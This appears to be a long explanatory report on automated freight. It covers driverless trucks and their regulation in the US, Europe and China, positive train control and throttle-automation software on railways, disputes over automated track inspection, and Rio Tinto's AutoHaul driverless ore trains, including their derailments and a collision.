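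Aurora was able to run trucks without an observer by adding another make of truck. In October 2025 it announced a fleet based on the International LT, made by International Motors, and said it would modify the trucks itself. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reported that these trucks would run without what Aurora called a "partner-requested observer". They entered service in July 2026 with nobody in the cab. According to the investment bank Morgan Stanley, PACCAR and Volvo still had not fully approved running without an observer at that point. The July launch is therefore poor evidence that PACCAR's doubts had gone away, since Aurora used a different manufacturer's truck.

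### Why an empty cab is worth having

A truck driver in the United States may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty. The limit is meant to prevent crashes caused by fatigue, and it has a large effect on long routes.

Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, or 16.7 hours of driving at an average of 60 mph. A driver working alone covers 660 miles in the first 11 hours, must then rest for 10, and finishes in another 5.7 hours. With the half-hour break that the rules also require, the trip takes a little over 27 hours. A driverless truck could take about 17 hours, plus any stop for fuel. Aurora says it can cut the time "nearly in half", but the saving is closer to 40% compared with a driver who takes only the minimum rest.

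The difference over a week is larger. VnExpress' *Aurora mở rộng tuyến xe tải tự hành đến Texas*, a Vietnamese report on a case study by Aurora, puts a human driver at three trips a week on this route and the software at eight. The daily limit alone would allow the human about five. The rest of the gap comes from weekly limits, which cap on-duty time at 60 hours in seven days or 70 in eight. Three trips take 50 hours of driving. A fourth would bring driving time to 67 hours, and time spent inspecting the truck and waiting at loading docks also counts as on-duty time.

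Eight trips would keep the truck moving for about 133 of the week's 168 hours, leaving roughly four hours per trip for fuel, inspection and changing trailers. Bad weather also limits driverless running, so the truck could make eight trips only in a good week. Some carriers already keep trucks moving with two drivers who take turns driving and sleeping. The software's main advantage over such a team is that it costs less than a second driver.

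Driving software doesn't necessarily cost less than a human driver. Kodiak will charge the carrier DTL Transport 97 cents for each mile its software drives, according to *Автопілот для фури коштує як живий водій*, a Ukrainian report from 24tv.ua that cites TechCrunch. A driver in the southern United States costs about 90 to 92 cents a mile, including taxes and other expenses. DTL still expects to benefit financially because each truck should cover 225,000 miles a year. For example, if a truck costs $40,000 a year to own and one driver would take it 100,000 miles, the higher mileage would cut the ownership cost from 40 cents a mile to about 18. That saving is larger than the extra 5 to 7 cents a mile for the software.

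Current fleets drive far fewer miles per truck than DTL expects. Aurora's fleet drove about 60,000 miles between the end of June and early October 2026, roughly what one truck would cover in that time at DTL's expected rate. Aurora was still introducing new trucks at the time, so its low mileage doesn't show that the business can't work. But nobody has yet shown publicly that a fleet of trucks with no one on board can keep up the pace DTL expects for a year.

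Trucks can't run the extra hours while someone has to be in the cab, unless companies change crews along the way. Safety drivers are subject to the same limits on hours as other drivers, and an observer who has been awake for 17 hours is too tired to monitor the truck well.

### The people who remain

Besides driving, long-haul drivers check tyres and lights, connect trailers, refuel, talk to the police, and put out warning triangles after a breakdown. When the cab is empty, other people have to do this work.

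At the terminal, staff inspect the truck, refuel it and attach the trailer. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which sets inspection standards used across North America, has a procedure for automated trucks in which trained staff inspect the truck before it leaves and again every 24 hours on the road. A truck that passes can drive by roadside inspection stations without stopping. The inspection therefore happens where someone can fix any defects, but the carrier's own staff do work that a police officer might otherwise have done.

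People also still drive the local routes. Value Truck, a carrier that hauls freight across the Mexican border, plans to have Aurora's software drive the long stretches from Dallas to Laredo and from Fort Worth to Phoenix. Aurora says this will free the carrier's own drivers for local work. Roadside crews are needed whenever a truck stops with a fault it can't clear, and the nearest crew may be an hour or more away on the emptier parts of the road to Phoenix.

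Remote assistants do the work that can't wait for a crew. An Aurora specialist can suggest a way around an obstruction or clear a stopped truck to leave, but cannot steer, accelerate or brake. The software can reject an unsafe suggestion, which protects against an assistant who misreads a camera image or an impostor who gets access to the assistant's screen. But if the software is wrong about the scene, the assistant cannot overrule it by driving the truck remotely.

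There is no public figure for how many trucks one Aurora specialist covers, but the number strongly affects how often trucks must wait for help. Suppose each truck needs help once every five hours, at random, and each request takes five minutes on average. One specialist with 20 trucks would be busy a third of the time, so one request in three would have to wait. If two specialists shared 40 trucks, only about one request in six would wait, because either could take the next call. With 60 trucks, a single specialist would receive an hour's work every hour, and the queue would keep growing.

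Requests for remote assistance tend to cluster rather than arrive at random. A hailstorm over Interstate 45 or a closed junction in Houston would leave many trucks needing help within minutes of each other. A company that staffed for an average day would then have too few assistants when they matter most. To judge whether remote assistance works, a regulator would need data on the longest waits as well as the average ones.

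The rules for these workers are also less settled than those for drivers. A truck driver needs a commercial licence, medical certificates and drug tests. In 2023 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies and their drivers, asked the public whether remote assistants should meet similar requirements. There is a reasonable case for some requirements, because an assistant who has been on shift for 16 hours may well release a truck into a lane that isn't clear, even though the job doesn't require the eyesight and reflexes to brake from 65 mph.

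### Triangles, beacons and federal law

NHTSA sets vehicle standards, FMCSA regulates carriers, and the states decide who or what may drive on their roads. No single federal law determines whether a truck may run without a driver. Texas has welcomed driverless trucks from the start, which is one reason so many developers are there, but a 2025 law now requires companies to obtain state authorisation.

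Many federal rules implicitly assume that a driver is present. The one that caused the most trouble requires a driver who breaks down on a highway or its shoulder to set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes of stopping. On an ordinary road, one goes about 10 feet from the truck, another about 100 feet ahead, and the third about 100 feet behind. On a divided highway, the farthest goes 200 feet behind the truck, and near a hill or bend it may go as far as 500 feet.

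In 2023 Aurora asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead of warning triangles. FMCSA refused in December 2024 and Aurora sued, but it dropped the suit in 2025 after the agency granted a temporary waiver. The waivers had to be renewed every three months, which made them a poor basis for buying several hundred trucks. In October 2026 FMCSA granted a five-year exemption, lasting until 7 October 2031, to any carrier operating trucks with Level 4 systems.

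FMCSA received more than 400 comments beforehand. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles and publishes Land Line, asked what would happen if the truck was lying on its side or the beacons had failed. It also said that Aurora's research did not cover the full range of curves, hills, weather and trailer types. FMCSA replied that triangles also fall over, that injured drivers may be unable to place them, and that it had no data suggesting beacons fail more often.

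The agency answers the first complaint better than the second. Beacons come on immediately, and nobody has to walk along the shoulder beside fast traffic to place them. On a straight road, an approaching driver should see them from a long way off. Around a bend, though, a triangle 500 feet behind the truck gives a driver at 65 mph about five seconds of extra warning, which a beacon on the cab can't provide if the cab is out of sight. Federal law allows such an exemption only if safety is likely to be at least as good as under the rule. A lack of data about failures doesn't establish that. Five years of driverless breakdowns could supply the data if FMCSA required companies to publish it.

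Kostas Giannoulias, a trucker who hauls freight in a cargo van through areas where Aurora operates, petitioned the Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals in September over the earlier waivers. He argued that a disabled driverless truck with beacons but no warning triangles puts him at particular risk. FMCSA called this speculative, since he would have to meet such a truck, find it broken down, and crash because of the missing triangles. On 5 October the court refused to suspend the waiver, without deciding whether the waivers were lawful. The same day, Giannoulias asked it to reconsider, citing internal documents that he says came from a current Aurora employee. Aurora asked the court to seal them.

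Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* describes an NHTSA proposal for vehicles that only software can drive. Manufacturers would no longer have to fit these vehicles with manual controls for turn signals, hazard lights and headlight beams. The proposal would make little difference to Aurora's current trucks, which have ordinary cabs, but it would help a manufacturer that wanted to build a truck without a cab.

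The same proposal would standardise an optional cyan lamp to show that software is driving. Police could then tell that there is no driver to question. One member of the public, Maxim Vovenko, warned that motorists who see the lamp might cut in front of the truck, expecting it to yield. Some probably would, which is dangerous because a loaded truck needs well over 100 metres to stop. NHTSA accepted comments until 26 November 2026.

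In July, NHTSA had also warned about automated vehicles at emergency scenes, where a police officer's hand signals may contradict the traffic lights and fire hoses may lie across a lane that the map shows as open. Texas's authorisation rules require companies to tell emergency services how to handle their automated vehicles.

The Department of Transportation, which oversees both agencies, published a wider strategy in September. *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes it as a clearer path from limited deployments to broader ones. The strategy can't change laws passed by Congress or the states. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2025, would let Level 4 trucks operate across state lines with nobody on board, exempt them from rules about drivers' hours and licences, and permanently allow cab-mounted beacons. Without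 such a law, developers depend on a temporary exemption and on states that may change their rules.

### California and the Teamsters

California long banned even the testing of automated vehicles heavier than 10,000 pounds. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles lifted the ban on 28 April 2026 and issued its first permits to Aurora and Kodiak in August. A safety driver must stay behind the wheel, according to Popa (2026) in *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road*. Removing the safety driver would require a further permit. Trucks also may not test on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or below unless they are taking a direct route between destinations. Kodiak had a handful of trucks running at the time, mostly around its office in Mountain View.

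Teamsters California, part of the union that represents many American truck drivers, sued on 5 August, just before the permits came out. It asked Alameda Superior Court to repeal the rules. The union says the department avoided its duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks, and did not properly weigh the danger to other road users.

A judge could accept the first of these claims, that the department skipped a required study, without deciding whether the trucks are safe. If the union won on that ground alone, the department could carry out the study and adopt much the same rules again. That would still delay the trucks, and it would produce an official estimate of job losses that the union could use when the state considers allowing trucks with no one in the cab.

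California has few test trucks, but it matters to driverless freight because the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach handle a large share of the country's imports. Freight going east from the ports passes through Phoenix. As long as California requires someone at the wheel, a driverless truck heading from Texas towards the coast has to end its trip or pick up a driver before the state line.

### Europe and China

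European rules put more emphasis on a named person responsible for the vehicle. Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021, provided that a "technical supervisor" can switch the system off and approve manoeuvres remotely. Like Aurora's specialist, the supervisor does not drive, but German law defines the role, while in the United States each company largely defines it. A 2022 European Union regulation sets technical requirements for fully automated vehicles, including those travelling between freight hubs. Each member country still controls its own traffic law, so approval of a vehicle doesn't by itself allow it to drive itself from Rotterdam to Warsaw.

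Deployment has been slower in Europe than in Texas. In 2019 the Swedish company Einride put a small electric truck without a cab on a public road, where it drove a short route at very low speed. The manufacturer MAN tested an automated truck on a German motorway in 2024 with a safety driver on board. The incentive to automate further is strong, since EU rules normally limit a driver to nine hours of driving a day, two fewer than in the United States.

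China has large fleets of driverless trucks in places closed to ordinary traffic. One open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia began using 100 of them in 2025. Rules are stricter on public roads, where the transport ministry's trial guidelines of December 2023 encourage automated freight between fixed points but say that trucks should in principle carry a safety officer. For robotaxis, the guidelines allow remote safety officers if a city agrees, each supervising no more than three vehicles. American federal rules contain no such ratio. That limit is cautious and would make remote supervision expensive, so companies would have less reason to take people out of the cab.

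### Safety, secrecy and jobs

Developers' best argument for the safety of their trucks is that software doesn't get tired. This makes driverless trips to Phoenix profitable and also removes one cause of fatal crashes. Some of their other claims are careless. Aurora's president, Ossa Fisher, told CBS News that its sensors detect objects ten football fields ahead, "37 seconds faster than your average human". A truck at 65 mph takes about 37 seconds to drive that distance, so the claim would be true only if the average human didn't notice an object until reaching it.

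OOIDA's president, Todd Spencer, calls the beacon exemption a "corporate carve-out" for an industry that resists "even minimal transparency and accountability". His members compete with the companies he is criticising, and some would lose work, but this doesn't make him wrong about the secrecy. In 2025 the association asked the government to require testing, safety data and crash reports, according to Land Line's *Aurora plans to expand routes*. Companies already have to report crashes, but mandatory tests and performance data would be new, and they could supply some of the mileage figures outsiders need to compare driverless trucks with ordinary ones. Developers can reasonably object to publishing their software, but mileage and breakdown figures reveal very little about how it works.

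Nils Jaeger, who runs Volvo Autonomous Solutions, says there are too few drivers to carry the freight. OOIDA has argued for years that there is no real shortage, and that drivers leave because long-haul work pays too little for the time it takes. If OOIDA is right, carriers could hire enough drivers by paying more, and automation is a way to avoid doing so. But Kodiak's software costs slightly more per mile than a driver, which suggests that avoiding wages is not the only reason to automate.

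The number of jobs at stake is still small. If Aurora had 1,000 trucks and each covered 225,000 miles a year, they would do the work of about 2,250 drivers who each cover 100,000. The United States has around two million heavy-truck drivers. But drivers on long routes across the South would lose work first, and a transfer to local work helps only those whose employers have it to offer. An economic study of the kind the Teamsters want could estimate how many drivers would be able to transfer, and it would be more useful if done before the trucks arrive.

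## How much of a freight train's driving is done by software?

On an American main line, software may control the throttle for much of a trip, and positive train control (PTC) can brake the train as a backup. Two people still ride in the cab, as a contested federal rule generally requires. They usually start and stop the train themselves and deal with whatever the software can't detect.

### A train and its crew

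A Union Pacific train that derailed in Kansas on 15 October 2026 had three locomotives at the front, two in the middle and 171 loaded cars of containers and motor vehicles. An engineer drives a train like this, while the conductor keeps track of the cars and orders, watches for signals, and goes to look when something is wrong.

The engineer controls all five locomotives from the front one using distributed power, which sends throttle and brake commands by radio to the locomotives further back. Wabtec, the largest American maker of locomotives, says on its page *Digital Intelligence* that its version dates back more than fifty years and is on over 21,000 locomotives in 17 countries. Distributed power removes the need for a crew on each locomotive, but the engineer still decides how to drive.

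It also helps with braking. A pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train, and the brakes on each car come on when the pressure in the pipe drops, so the train stops if the pipe breaks. A drop in pressure takes many seconds to travel down a long train, so releasing air from the middle as well as the front brings the brakes on sooner.

The Kansas train was doing about 56 mph when a penalty brake application, the kind that automatic equipment makes, stopped it. According to the federal investigators' preliminary report, relayed by Horner (2026) in *What happened in the rail industry this week?*, the engineer checked the radio links to the mid-train locomotives and to the device on the last car, restored the air pressure and set off again. Shortly afterwards an emergency brake application stopped the train, and the derailment was discovered only when the conductor looked out and saw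 it. The investigators have not yet given a cause.

### How PTC stops a train

Suppose a train is approaching a work zone at 50 mph. Its onboard computer finds the train's position by GPS and compares it with a digital map of the track's speed limits, signals, switches and work zone boundaries. Equipment beside the track reports the state of signals and switches to a server in the railroad's back office. IEEE's *Positive Train Control* describes how the server then broadcasts movement authorities, or permissions to travel as far as a stated point. This train's authority ends where the work zone begins.

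The computer continuously predicts how far the train would travel before stopping if it started braking now. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, the inputs include the train's speed and weight, the locomotive's control settings, and the slope and curvature of the track. When the predicted stopping point gets close to the work zone, the computer warns the engineer. If the engineer slows down enough, the computer does nothing more.

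If the engineer doesn't respond in time, the computer makes a penalty brake application, using the train's ordinary braking force. If the train still isn't slowing enough, the computer can make an emergency application. The crew cannot cancel either one, and they can release the brakes only after the train has stopped.

The difficult part is predicting the stopping distance. The formula for a truck's stopping distance also works for a train, with an added term for the slope:

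d = v·t + v²/(2(a − g·s))

As before, v is speed, t is the brake delay and a is the deceleration, here measured on level track. The new terms are g, gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²), and s, the downhill slope as a fraction.

If the brakes slow the train at 0.15 m/s² with no delay, it stops from 50 mph in about 1.7 km on level track. On a 1% descent, gravity cancels about two-thirds of the braking, and the train needs about 4.8 km and seven minutes to stop. On a slope steeper than about 1.5%, the same braking would never stop it. Crews therefore start down steep grades slowly, with more braking force already applied.

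Small errors in the inputs also matter much more downhill. If the brakes are 10% weaker than the computer's estimate, the train overshoots by about 185 metres on level track but by almost 2 km on the 1% descent. PTC designers can allow for this by making the computer brake earlier, but too large a margin slows trains that a skilled engineer could have handled safely and reduces the number of trains the line can carry.

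### What PTC doesn't prevent

Congress required PTC after a commuter train and a freight train collided at Chatsworth, California, in 2008, killing 25 people. PTC is designed to prevent accidents like that one, in which a crew fails to obey a limit the railroad has already set. Its track database does not include hazards such as a car stalled on a crossing or a cracked wheel. The Association of American Railroads, the freight railroads' trade group, lists track failures, equipment failures and vehicles on crossings among the causes of accidents that PTC does not prevent. Most people who die in American rail accidents are trespassers or road users at crossings, and PTC does almost nothing to prevent these deaths.

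Some collisions between trains also remain possible. Operating rules sometimes let a train pass a red signal at "restricted speed", slow enough to stop within half the distance the engineer can see. PTC cannot measure how far the engineer can see, so it enforces only the upper limit of 15 or 20 mph. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Information Guide on Positive Train Control* (2022) notes that trains have rear-ended others at or below this limit when visibility was poor.

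PTC also depends on people and other equipment for its information. Most versions rely on the signalling system to detect trains, usually through an electric circuit in the rails. If the circuit fails to detect a stationary train, the signal behind it may show clear, and PTC may let the next train through. In another case the agency describes, a track worker asked for protection on the wrong one of two main tracks. PTC enforces the work zone that the dispatcher enters, even if the workers are somewhere else.

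The lines that require PTC make up about 41% of the US rail network, but they include the busiest freight routes. If a train's PTC won't start, the train may not set out on these lines. If PTC fails during the trip, the train may continue at reduced speed to the next place that can repair it, and the crew must obey signals and limits without its protection.

Like PTC, the European Train Control System (ETCS) compares a train's speed with a predicted braking curve and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. The PTC used by the big American freight railroads relies mainly on GPS and supplements existing signals, whereas an ETCS train reads transponders fixed between the rails and measures its distance from the last one. In ETCS Level 2, a control centre sends movement authorities by radio to a screen in the cab, so the railway can remove the signals beside the track. After ETCS brakes for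 excess speed, the driver can often continue without stopping completely. Some European railways also add automatic operation to ETCS.

### Software on the throttle

Energy-management software can choose a train's speed within the limits that PTC enforces. Wabtec's Trip Optimizer calculates a speed for each stretch of the route so that the train should arrive on time using as little fuel as possible. For example, it may speed the train up before a short hill and ease off near the top, letting momentum carry the train over.

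The software must also limit the forces within the train. When the front of a long train is going downhill and the back is still climbing, the couplings between them are strained, and a sudden change of throttle can break one. To slow the train gently, the software often uses dynamic braking, in which the locomotives' motors act as generators and resist the wheels' motion. In many installations the engineer still applies the air brakes.

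LEADER, a competing system from New York Air Brake, began as a display that recommended throttle settings to the engineer. Later versions can operate the controls while the engineer supervises and intervenes if necessary.

According to Wabtec, 12,000 locomotives worldwide had Trip Optimizer by January 2024, and the software had automatically controlled trains for more than a billion miles. Wabtec also claimed that the software had saved 752 million gallons of fuel, or about three-quarters of a gallon per automatic mile. The savings are estimates, because nobody can measure how much fuel the same train would have burned on the same day with an engineer controlling the throttle.

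These totals don't show the American share. Wabtec's chief technology officer, Gebhardt (2025), told Congress that the US fleet had more than 28,000 locomotives, so Trip Optimizer was on fewer than half of them even if every equipped locomotive was American. The share of trains could be higher, since a train needs the software only on its lead locomotive. Trip Optimizer is still spreading. CSX, a large railroad in the eastern United States, will have the software on the older locomotives it is modernising, according to Cowcatcher Magazine's *Wabtec Corp delivers strong 2025 results*.

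An engineer typically gets the train moving, lets software control the throttle on the open line, and takes over again for stops and difficult track. While the software is driving, the engineer watches the signals and the track ahead, talks to the dispatcher by radio, and makes sure the horn sounds at crossings. An alarm sounds in the cab if the engineer hasn't touched the controls for a while, and the train brakes if nobody responds. The alarm can confirm that the engineer is awake enough to press a button, but not that they are watching the track ahead.

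### Yards and dispatching centres

In yards, where crews sort cars into trains, automation has often moved the driver out of the cab, but a person still does the driving. A worker on the ground uses a control unit, usually worn on a belt or vest, to set the locomotive's speed and direction and apply its brakes. The same person may also couple the cars and throw the switches. If the radio link fails or the unit tilts because its wearer has fallen, the locomotive stops. This simple response works in yards because trains there move slowly and a stopped locomotive rarely endangers anyone.

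On main lines, dispatchers watch screens that show which sections of track are occupied, and they use software to set routes and issue movement authorities. On a single-track line, trains going in opposite directions can pass only at a siding. A two-mile train doesn't fit in a siding that is a mile and a half long, so a shorter train has to wait there while the longer one passes on the main track. Planning software can compare hundreds of such arrangements and suggest the one with the least delay.

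A bad plan normally causes delays rather than a collision. Separate safety logic in the signalling equipment blocks any route that conflicts with one already set, whether a dispatcher or a computer requested it. On lines without signals, the dispatching software checks that new authorities don't overlap with existing ones. The software can't detect when a track worker names the wrong track over the radio, so dispatchers and workers repeat these messages back to each other.

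### Who should inspect the track?

PTC will let a train run at full speed onto track that has shifted out of line, because its database contains speed limits but not the condition of the rails. Railroads find most such faults by inspection. Under rules that date largely from 1971, inspectors must check most busy main lines twice a week, on foot or from a truck with rail wheels.

Automated track inspection uses lasers and cameras on a locomotive or rail car to measure track geometry, including the distance between the rails, their alignment and their relative height. The Association of American Railroads' *Enhancing Rail Safety Through Automated Track Inspections* (2025) points out that the machines measure track under the weight of a train, which a person on foot can't do. Railroads may already use the machines as often as they like, but there is a dispute over whether they may then send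 out inspectors less often.

The railroads asked in April 2025 to cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month. In December the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted a five-year waiver that allows weekly inspections. In return, a railroad must run the machines over the track at least monthly and find no more than two geometry defects per 100 miles tested. It must also find no more than 0.1 severe defects per 100 miles, meaning those that require it to lower the track's speed class by two or more steps, for example from 60 mph to 25 mph. A railroad that exceeds either limit must return to the normal inspection schedule until the track improves.

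Union Pacific began using the waiver in March 2026 and BNSF, another of the largest railroads, in April. CSX gave notice that it would start on 1 July, on about 3,000 route miles that include most of its lines along the Interstate 95 corridor, as BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) reported. BMWED is the track workers' union. It opposes the waiver, and published these counts from the records that the three railroads filed before they started:

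| Railroad | All defects found by inspectors | Geometry defects among them | Defects found by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| CSX | 252 | 0 | 60 |

In this table, inspectors found far more defects in total, but the machines found more of the geometry defects they are built to measure. This is why Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) can claim that the machines found five times as many geometry defects as visual inspection, while BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) claims that people found 7.9 times as many defects of all kinds in the waiver's first month. The trade group's figure of 200 times as many defects comes from one test, and nothing in these records is close to it.

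A loose fastener and a dangerous kink also count equally in the totals. Union Pacific says routine maintenance could safely deal with 96% of what its inspectors found on the waiver routes. But on BNSF, inspectors found at least 42 severe geometry defects, while the machines found ten. This is the union's strongest figure because these are serious faults of the kind the machines are supposed to catch. However, inspectors pass much more often, so they have more chances to find a defect first.

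Machines also flag defects that inspectors can't confirm. At CSX, these made up a third of all flagged defects. Some were probably false alarms, but others may have been real faults that appear only under a train's weight.

Inspectors look for rotten ties, loose fasteners, blocked drains, damaged switches and washed-out ballast (the stone under the track). The trade group accepts that people are better at checking switches and vegetation, but argues that bad ties, spikes and ballast typically show up in the track's geometry too. These defects may show up there only after the rails have started to move, and a washout after a storm needs to be found before next month's measurement.

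BMWED says machines can detect only 26% of all track defects and only people can find the other 74%. Elsewhere on the same page, it describes the 74% as a share of the defects that human inspectors identified. That excludes defects only a machine would find, so the figure can't apply to all defects.

Visual inspection also has limits. A commuter train derailed outside Toronto's Union Station in February 2026 after screws holding the rail came loose or went missing on nine consecutive ties. The transit agency's investigation, reported in CityNews' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026), found that inspectors can't reliably tell how firmly screws hold by looking at them, and that yearly measurements of the track's geometry were too infrequent to catch the deterioration. More frequent machine measurements or a physical test of the screws might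 have helped.

The effect of fewer inspections is easier to estimate. Suppose a fault that only a person can detect appears at a random time, and the next inspector always spots it. The fault would last 1.75 days on average with two evenly spaced inspections a week, and 3.5 days with one. On a line with 40 trains a day, going from two inspections a week to one would raise the average number of trains that cross the fault before it is found from about 70 to about 140.

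Railroads say they can make up for this by sending inspectors where the risk is highest, such as switches and rail joints. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reports that a BNSF pilot reduced the rate of geometry defects by 63% between Los Angeles and Chicago. This is good evidence for measuring track often and repairing the defects found, but weaker evidence for cutting visual inspections, because the pilot changed the frequency of both kinds of inspection at once and the result covers only geometry. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Tracks Act*, which the union supports, would keep the machines and require two visual inspections a week on main lines built for Class 3 speeds or higher, which for freight means 40 mph and above.

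Derailments should eventually provide a better test, but the early reports are hard to use. Union Pacific said in September that track faults had caused no derailments on its waiver routes. BMWED had counted three derailments there in little over a month but didn't give their causes, so both statements may be true. Union Pacific also says it inspects more than the waiver requires, so its record is less informative about what happens when a railroad does the minimum.

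Norfolk Southern's line near Altoona, Pennsylvania, had two derailments after it came under the waiver in August. The company told the local paper that it had not reduced inspections there (Altoona Mirror, *Norfolk Southern*, 2026), so the derailments aren't evidence against reduced inspections, and a year without any wouldn't have shown that one inspection a week is enough. The Federal Railroad Administration anticipated in its waiver letter that a railroad that kept inspecting as often as before couldn't use its results to argue that fewer inspections are safe.

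## Which freight trains run without a crew, and why are there so few?

Freight trains with nobody on board run mainly on private railways that serve mines. The largest operation is AutoHaul, which Rio Tinto uses to move iron ore across the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. On public railways, almost every freight train still has someone in the cab. Software can already control the throttle on those trains, but it is harder to replace what a crew does when something blocks the track or breaks.

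### How AutoHaul works

A typical AutoHaul train has three diesel locomotives and 240 wagons, is 2.5 km long and weighs 28,000 tonnes, according to *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*, an article by Yusuf, MacDonald and other engineers at Hitachi, which developed the system with Rio Tinto. The trains run from 16 mines to ports about 300 km away. Rio Tinto moved more than 320 million tonnes by rail in 2022, according to the trade journalist Julie Sneider. That works out at over 30 loaded trains a day.

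AutoHaul adds automatic operation to the European Train Control System (ETCS), so software drives the train within the limits that ETCS enforces. Messages travel mainly by data radio, with a satellite link as backup.

Two groups supervise the trains from Perth, about 1,500 km away. Train controllers manage the traffic. A separate team watches the alarms and video from its assigned trains throughout each journey, as drivers once did on board, and orders repairs. A train brakes automatically, without waiting for either group, if a trackside detector finds an overheated bearing or dragging equipment, if critical equipment fails, if something obstructs a crossing, or if the train hits something.

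Operators in Perth can't reconnect a brake hose remotely, so maintenance workers have to travel to a train that stops with a fault, and sometimes a second train goes to recover it. There is no public figure for how long this takes. Workers 150 km away, driving at 80 km/h, would need almost two hours to reach the train and might then have to walk its length to find the fault. Drivers used to be on board already, but Rio Tinto says that getting them to and from trains mid-journey took almost 1.5 million km of road travel a year.

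### Lasers at the crossings

AutoHaul territory had 47 public crossings with active warnings in 2022, according to a Rio Tinto engineer's presentation, *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety* (Hughes, 2022). Laser scanners beside each crossing look for objects between the barriers. In one case, a truck stayed between the barriers too long, and the train stopped about 55 metres short of the crossing. Controllers can also check a crossing by camera. The scanners have to work despite wildlife, dust, the sun, and reflections from the barriers.

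A scanner at a crossing can work better than a driver's eyes because it can detect a stalled truck while the train is still several kilometres away. But a loaded train needs at least 700 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 36 seconds at an assumed speed of 70 km/h. If a car stalls on the crossing half a minute before the train arrives, the train will probably hit it, whether or not there is a driver on board. Hughes notes that drivers try to intervene in such cases but rarely succeed.

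The scanners cover only the crossings. If a boulder falls onto open track, the onboard collision detector stops the train only after the impact, which limits the damage. Hitachi Rail has described a trial of obstacle detection over 100 km of track, planned to last three to six months.

### Three derailments and a collision

Australia's rail safety regulator accredited AutoHaul in May 2018, and by 2022 AutoHaul trains had covered more than 30 million km. Three derailed between September 2022 and February 2024, injuring no one.

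The September 2022 derailment closed a line for over a week, according to AMSJ's *Mining giant investigates driverless vehicle accident*. In June 2023 about 30 wagons derailed near the port of Dampier, damaging 700 metres of track. Rio Tinto said that track geometry was the likely cause and that automation played no part. The regulator's first indications were that the onboard safety systems had worked, according to Trains' *Investigation begins after autonomous ore train derails in Australia*. *Rio Tinto autonomous train derails in Western Australia* reports that the third derailment involved about 38 wagons of an empty train.

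A collision on 13 May 2024 is more relevant to how people oversee these trains. A train sent to recover a broken-down ore train ran into it about 80 km from the town of Karratha. The crash affected 22 wagons and three locomotives. Rio Tinto said nobody was in the vicinity, according to *Fully loaded Rio Tinto’s autonomous train crashes in Australia*, but the Mining and Energy Union, which represents workers on the railway, said five maintenance workers had to get away from the disabled train before the impact.

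The union blames a command called the "on-site" override. It says Rio Tinto developed the override for locomotives with human drivers, who would stop near a disabled train and pick up a colleague on the ground. Controllers in Perth allegedly sent the command to an autonomous train instead. AMSJ's *Mining giant’s safety systems ‘catastrophically failed’ says industry* reports that the company had introduced the override after an earlier collision, at Marandoo. The union says the company suspended it after the May crash.

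The union has an interest in blaming automation, and Rio Tinto maintained that AutoHaul and its operating procedures were safe. The national accident investigators didn't take up the case, but Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* reported that the rail safety regulator's inquiry was continuing. If the union's account is right, the system failed during a recovery, when workers were beside the track and controllers were mixing procedures for trains with and without drivers. Years of normal running would provide little evidence of how safe such recoveries are.

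Trains with drivers carry these risks too. In November 2018 a crewed ore train ran away in the same region, and controllers deliberately derailed it, which destroyed 245 wagons and 2 km of track. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's summary, *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022), lists the failure to tell drivers clearly about a safety-critical action as one of the causes. To tell whether crewed or crewless trains are safer, investigators would need accident rates per kilometre for both on similar track.

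### Why it works in the Pilbara

Rio Tinto owns the mines, track, trains and ports, so it could change all of them to suit AutoHaul without asking another railway to pay for anything. Its trains are also much alike, and software can predict braking more reliably for 240 similar ore wagons than for a train of grain hoppers, empty flatcars and chemical tanks that changes at every yard.

Delays also do less harm than they would on a busy public line, where a broken-down freight train can hold up passenger trains. After the 2023 derailment, an analyst quoted in *Rio Tinto autonomous iron ore train derailed* expected Rio Tinto to keep loading ships from stockpiles at the port.

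The number of crossings may be the biggest difference. AutoHaul has one active public crossing for about every 36 km of track. The 30-mile stretch of the Heart of Georgia Railroad where Parallel Systems has tested its vehicles has 43 crossings, or one every 1.1 km. Fitting scanners at crossings there, as Rio Tinto did, would take about thirty times as many scanners per kilometre, and the small railroad carries far less freight to cover the cost.

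Underground mine railways have no public crossings. *Rail Haulage Systems* (Metzelaers, Brudek and Elliott, 2024) describes large rail projects at the Kiruna mine in Sweden and El Teniente in Chile. The mines' owners can keep people out of the tunnels while trains are running, which makes automation much easier than on a line that crosses farm roads.

### Railcars that drive themselves

On a long train, the crew adds little to the cost of moving each container. If a two-person crew costs $1,200 for a shift, it adds $6 per container on a train carrying 200 containers and $120 on a train carrying ten. Removing the crew therefore saves the most per container on short trains, and two American start-ups are building self-propelled railcars for such trains.

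Intramotev, based in St. Louis, runs its cars at a limestone mine in Cedarville, Michigan, for the mining company Carmeuse. Each train has six cars, three of them with batteries and motors, and no locomotive. FreightWaves' *Shippers told autonomous technology could lure freight from trucks to rail* (2026) describes how an operator sitting in a loader or pickup truck sends the train from the mine to the port, then uses a tablet to choose which car to empty and where. Cameras, radar and lidar let the train stop for obstacles on the way. Carmeuse calls this "supervised autonomy", which is fair because the operator decides when the train goes and what it unloads but doesn't drive it.

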